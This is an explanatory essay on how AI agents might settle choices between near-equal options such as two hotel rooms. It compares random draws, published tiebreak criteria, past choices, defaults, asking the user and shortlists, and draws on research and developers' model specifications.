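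The theorem also doesn't count against choosing by position. Feys suggests that nearly every realistic kind of information allows cases where the options are interchangeable, but an ordered web page is an exception because its first and second places always differ. The rule "take the first one listed" is deterministic, ignores names and always produces a winner. It takes the fourth way out by using the site's ordering as outside information. The theorem therefore shows that a deployer must accept some compromise, but it doesn't show that flipping a coin is a better compromise than following the list order.

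Taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem either. A deployer could ask a model five times which of two rooms to book and choose the one with more votes, since an odd number of votes always produces a winner. But if the model has no preference, the result is as arbitrary as a single answer and takes more compute.

### When the facts leave the answer open

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, asks which of two students should receive a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. The scholarship goes to A if only grades count and to B if only need does. If both criteria count, the answer depends on their relative weights, which the question doesn't specify.

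Venugopal conjectures that in such cases a model can't always achieve all of the following:

- *Correctness*: the answer follows from the facts given.
- *Non-bias*: the answer favours a student only if the facts justify it.
- *Usefulness*: the answer names a student.

The name refers to the CAP theorem, which says that when part of a computer network loses contact with the rest, the system must either withhold some replies or risk giving inconsistent ones.

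These definitions make the conjecture almost automatically true. If the facts support neither student, an answer that names one can't follow from the facts, and it favours that student without justification. Usefulness therefore conflicts with each of the other two goals. The only two goals a model can meet together are correctness and non-bias, which it does by asking or declining to answer.

The conflict is also easier to avoid when the agent acts than when it gives a verdict. An agent can book the courtyard room and report that nothing in the request favoured either room. The traveller gets a room, and the report is true and doesn't present the courtyard room as better. Under the formal argument, any selection between the two is biased, but Venugopal's definition in words only rules out presenting one option as preferable without stating an assumption.

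Venugopal warns that "both options are equally good" can be an unsupported claim. An agent with no information about the user's sleep knows that her request doesn't settle the choice, but not whether the rooms are equally good for her.

### Drawing lots

The strongest case for a random draw comes from choices between people. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on Broome's argument about equal claims, where a *claim* is something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery gives both a real chance of getting it, which Broome regards as the next best thing for the one who misses out.

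Broome extends this to unequal claims, arguing that a person whose claim is only slightly weaker should still have some chance. Jain and colleagues turn this into a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim, so claims of 0.9 and 0.6 would give chances of 60% and 40%. The obvious objection is that the weaker claim then wins four times in ten. Jain and colleagues reply partly that nobody measures claims precisely. In a standard census dataset, 95% of people have recorded features that fit both high and low earners, so a confident ranking may just reflect what the data leave out.

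Randomness also makes it less likely that the same person loses every time. Suppose two equally good applicants compete for one job at each of five firms, and every firm uses a model that favours the first name on a list. If the list is in the same order at every firm, the applicant listed second loses all five times. With a separate fair draw at each firm, that applicant would have a 1 in 32 chance of losing all five.

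A weighted lottery doesn't settle the scholarship question, because setting the odds requires the same missing weights for grades and financial need. The fairness argument has little force for hotel rooms, which have no claim to be chosen, though it has some for their owners.

When an agent is choosing between products, the main advantage of a random draw is that nobody can buy a favoured position. A draw is also quick and takes little computation. Its main weakness is that it cannot reflect any small reason for a choice that the agent might have missed. It can also produce inconsistent work. A coding agent that picked a library at random for each file would make the project harder to maintain, so it should draw once per project and keep the result.

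Wang objects that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and what it does, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. That matters only if AI agents can be accountable, which many philosophers doubt. The deployer remains accountable for deciding to use a lottery, and would find it hard to defend one for a choice as grave as the one Sartre's pupil faced.

### Why the model should not flip the coin itself

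If a deployer tells the model to "pick one at random", its sampling will still follow its own biases. Most of Buchanan and Foster's models, for example, strongly favoured one label for two identical portfolios. Copies of the model that receive the same list will therefore tend to make the same pick.

Models are also poor at generating random sequences. In *How Random is Random?*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models for series of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias tested, often more strongly than people do, although the older GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly.

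The draw should therefore come from an ordinary random number generator, which the agent can call as a tool. The software should assign a number to each option before the draw, draw only once and record the result. If an agent drew again half the times the river room came up, it would book the courtyard room 62.5% of the time, even with a fair generator.

Ordinary software can also fail to randomize properly. In 2009, Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to show Windows users in Europe a screen offering several web browsers, with the leading ones in random order. The first version shuffled them badly, and in one published test Internet Explorer appeared in the last of five places about half the time. A deployer should run the draw a few thousand times and count the results before relying on it.

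The Microsoft case is also a legal precedent for treating the order of a list as a competition issue. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 has since required the largest platforms to offer choice screens for browsers and search engines. These measures cover what platforms show to people and don't require an AI agent to randomise its purchases.

### A published second criterion

An agent can apply a fixed criterion instead of drawing lots. The deployer announces the criterion in advance, such as "if the request doesn't settle it, take the cheaper option" or "take the one that is easier to cancel". Anyone can check whether the agent followed it, and a user who dislikes it can ask for a different one. In Venugopal's terms, the selection becomes correct given a stated assumption.

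Ease of reversal is a particularly good criterion because it limits the damage when options look equal to the agent but the user prefers one of them. The agent doesn't need to know which one she prefers to protect her.

Price is a more familiar tiebreaker but easier to exploit. A seller who knows that agents break ties by price can win every tied sale by charging a cent less. Buyers gain a little if the products really are equal, but the seller might pay for the discount by lowering quality in a way that agents don't measure. If many agents use the same criterion, they also send all their business to one seller, as they would if they shared a position bias.

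Options can also tie on a fixed criterion. Chess tournaments apply a series of criteria based on opponents' results and direct encounters, and draw lots if players are still tied. Football leagues compare goal difference, then goals scored and other records, before drawing lots. An agent could do the same by choosing the option that is easier to cancel, or the cheaper one if that doesn't separate them, and picking at random if they are still tied.

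### Past choices and existing settings

The user's own history seems a better guide than a general rule. If she chose a quiet room herself on three earlier trips, that is a reason to book the courtyard room, and the options may never have been tied.

Past choices are hard to interpret because the record looks the same whatever the reason for the choice. Wang points out that someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or been torn and then formed a preference by deliberating.

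Past choices are even less informative about a user's preferences if the agent made them. Suppose an agent books a room facing the river on the first trip because the site listed it first. If the agent treats that booking as evidence of the user's taste, it books a river room again on the second trip, and by the fifth the record suggests a consistent preference that the user never had. An agent that uses past choices should therefore record who made each one and why, and exclude its own.

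Leaving an existing value unchanged preserves any useful information in it and avoids unnecessary changes. This makes most sense when the user or her employer set the value, and least when a seller did, since the seller profits from the settings the agent leaves unchanged. A new booking may have no existing state to preserve.

EU law restricts consent by default. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a trader needs the buyer's express consent to any extra charge, and a buyer who was charged because they didn't reject a pre-selected option can get the money back. In the Planet49 case of 2019, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't give valid consent to storing cookies on a user's device. Both rules concern what traders and websites owe to people, and neither settles whether an agent that submits a form with the insurance box ticked has consented for its user.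 But the reasoning behind them suggests that agents should remove paid extras and data sharing unless the user asked for them.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Asking is the only rule that can uncover a preference the user hasn't mentioned, but it costs her time and attention. An agent should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the option it would otherwise take is the wrong one, L is what that mistake would cost the user, and c is the cost of interrupting her.

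Suppose 10% of travellers care which room they get, and half of those want quiet and half want the view. Whichever room the agent books then has a 5% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that the user would pay 2 euros to avoid the time and distraction of a question.

| Booking | Cost of the wrong room | Expected loss without asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night, free cancellation | €20 | €1.00 | Book without asking |
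| Five nights, no refund | €150 | €7.50 | Ask |

The break-even point is a mistake that costs 40 euros. These amounts are only illustrative. The ability to cancel matters a lot because it lowers L, so the agent can act in cases where it would otherwise have to ask.

A question is useful only if different answers would lead to different bookings. Here they would, because travellers' preferences are evenly split between quiet and view. If the only travellers who cared were light sleepers, the agent should book the courtyard without asking, because nobody would mind getting it.

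An answer is worth more if the agent can reuse it. A question that saves one euro on each of ten similar trips is worth 10 euros, so asking once and remembering the reply would be worthwhile even for the one-night booking. Putting several questions in one message also means interrupting the user only once. But if the user is asleep and the last rooms are selling fast, c includes the risk of losing both.

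For a user who is truly indifferent, L is zero and asking is never worthwhile. Someone in the position of Sartre's pupil may not know the answer either, and neither option is "wrong" in a way that gives L a value. The main reason to hand him the decision is that it is his to make, and the formula leaves that out.

p is the hardest number to supply, because models often fail to detect when they lack information. A deployer could estimate it for each kind of task from how often users change or complain about the agent's picks, rather than from the model's own confidence.

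### Returning a shortlist

A shortlist is useful when there are many options and the user would struggle to say in advance what she wants. Wang describes an example from liver transplants. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for how far a donated organ should travel, and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They used software to remove the clearly inferior policies and left policymakers to choose among the Pareto-optimal ones, which meant deciding how many deaths a fairer distribution was worth.

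An agent booking a hotel for a traveller could narrow forty options to three and give the one difference about each that might matter to her. This takes more of her time than a single question, and she may not reply. The order of the list can also sway her instead of the agent, since people tend to favour the first option when they have little else to go on. The agent should therefore shuffle the shortlist, unless it has a reason for the order and states it.

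### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company's models should behave. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify actions that depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

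*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's changes. A model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should use the user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. It may also consider what the user would want on reflection, but OpenAI warns it not to treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

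Under this last principle, an agent that predicts that the traveller would like the courtyard can book it, but it shouldn't tell her that she chose it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Near-ties are difficult because a principle about respecting the user's intentions doesn't determine which room to book when she has none. In addition, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

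Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Anthropic wants Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request, including standards the user hasn't mentioned, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting wastes time, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. These measures lower both c and L in the formula.

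### The hotel booking under each rule

Suppose the traveller choosing between the two 110-euro rooms can cancel the courtyard room until the day before but the river room only until a week before, and the site has already selected the river room.

| Rule | What the agent does | What it tells the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Calls a random number generator, which selects the river room | "Your request fitted two rooms, so I drew one at random. The other faces a quiet courtyard and costs the same." |
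| Easier reversal | Books the courtyard room | "Two rooms fitted. I took the one you can cancel until the day before. The other has a river view." |
| Past choices | Finds three quiet rooms that she booked herself, and books the courtyard | "You chose quiet rooms on three earlier trips, so I booked the courtyard. There is also a river room at the same price." |
| Leaving things as they are | Keeps the river room | "The site had already selected the river room and I left it. A quiet courtyard room costs the same." |
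| Asking | Waits for an answer | "Would you prefer a quiet courtyard or a river view? The price is the same." |
| Shortlist | Sends both rooms in random order | "These two fit equally well on what you told me. They differ in the view, the noise and how late you can cancel." |

For this booking, the best rule is to choose the room that is easier to cancel, unless she has a record of choosing quiet rooms herself. It costs her nothing, and it gives her until the day before to correct a wrong guess. Keeping the site's selection is the weakest rule, because the site's reasons for selecting the river room may have nothing to do with her.

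Whichever rule the agent uses, it should tell her what settled the choice and mention the difference that might matter to her. If it drew lots, it shouldn't invent a reason, such as that the river room has "a lovely atmosphere", because she might take that as a judgement about the rooms and stop looking. Mentioning the "quiet courtyard" may be enough to remind a light sleeper to change the booking. If an agent makes hundreds of small picks a day, a message about each would take more attention than the picks are worth. It can log the trivial ones and mention only those that cost money, affect other people or become hard to undo.
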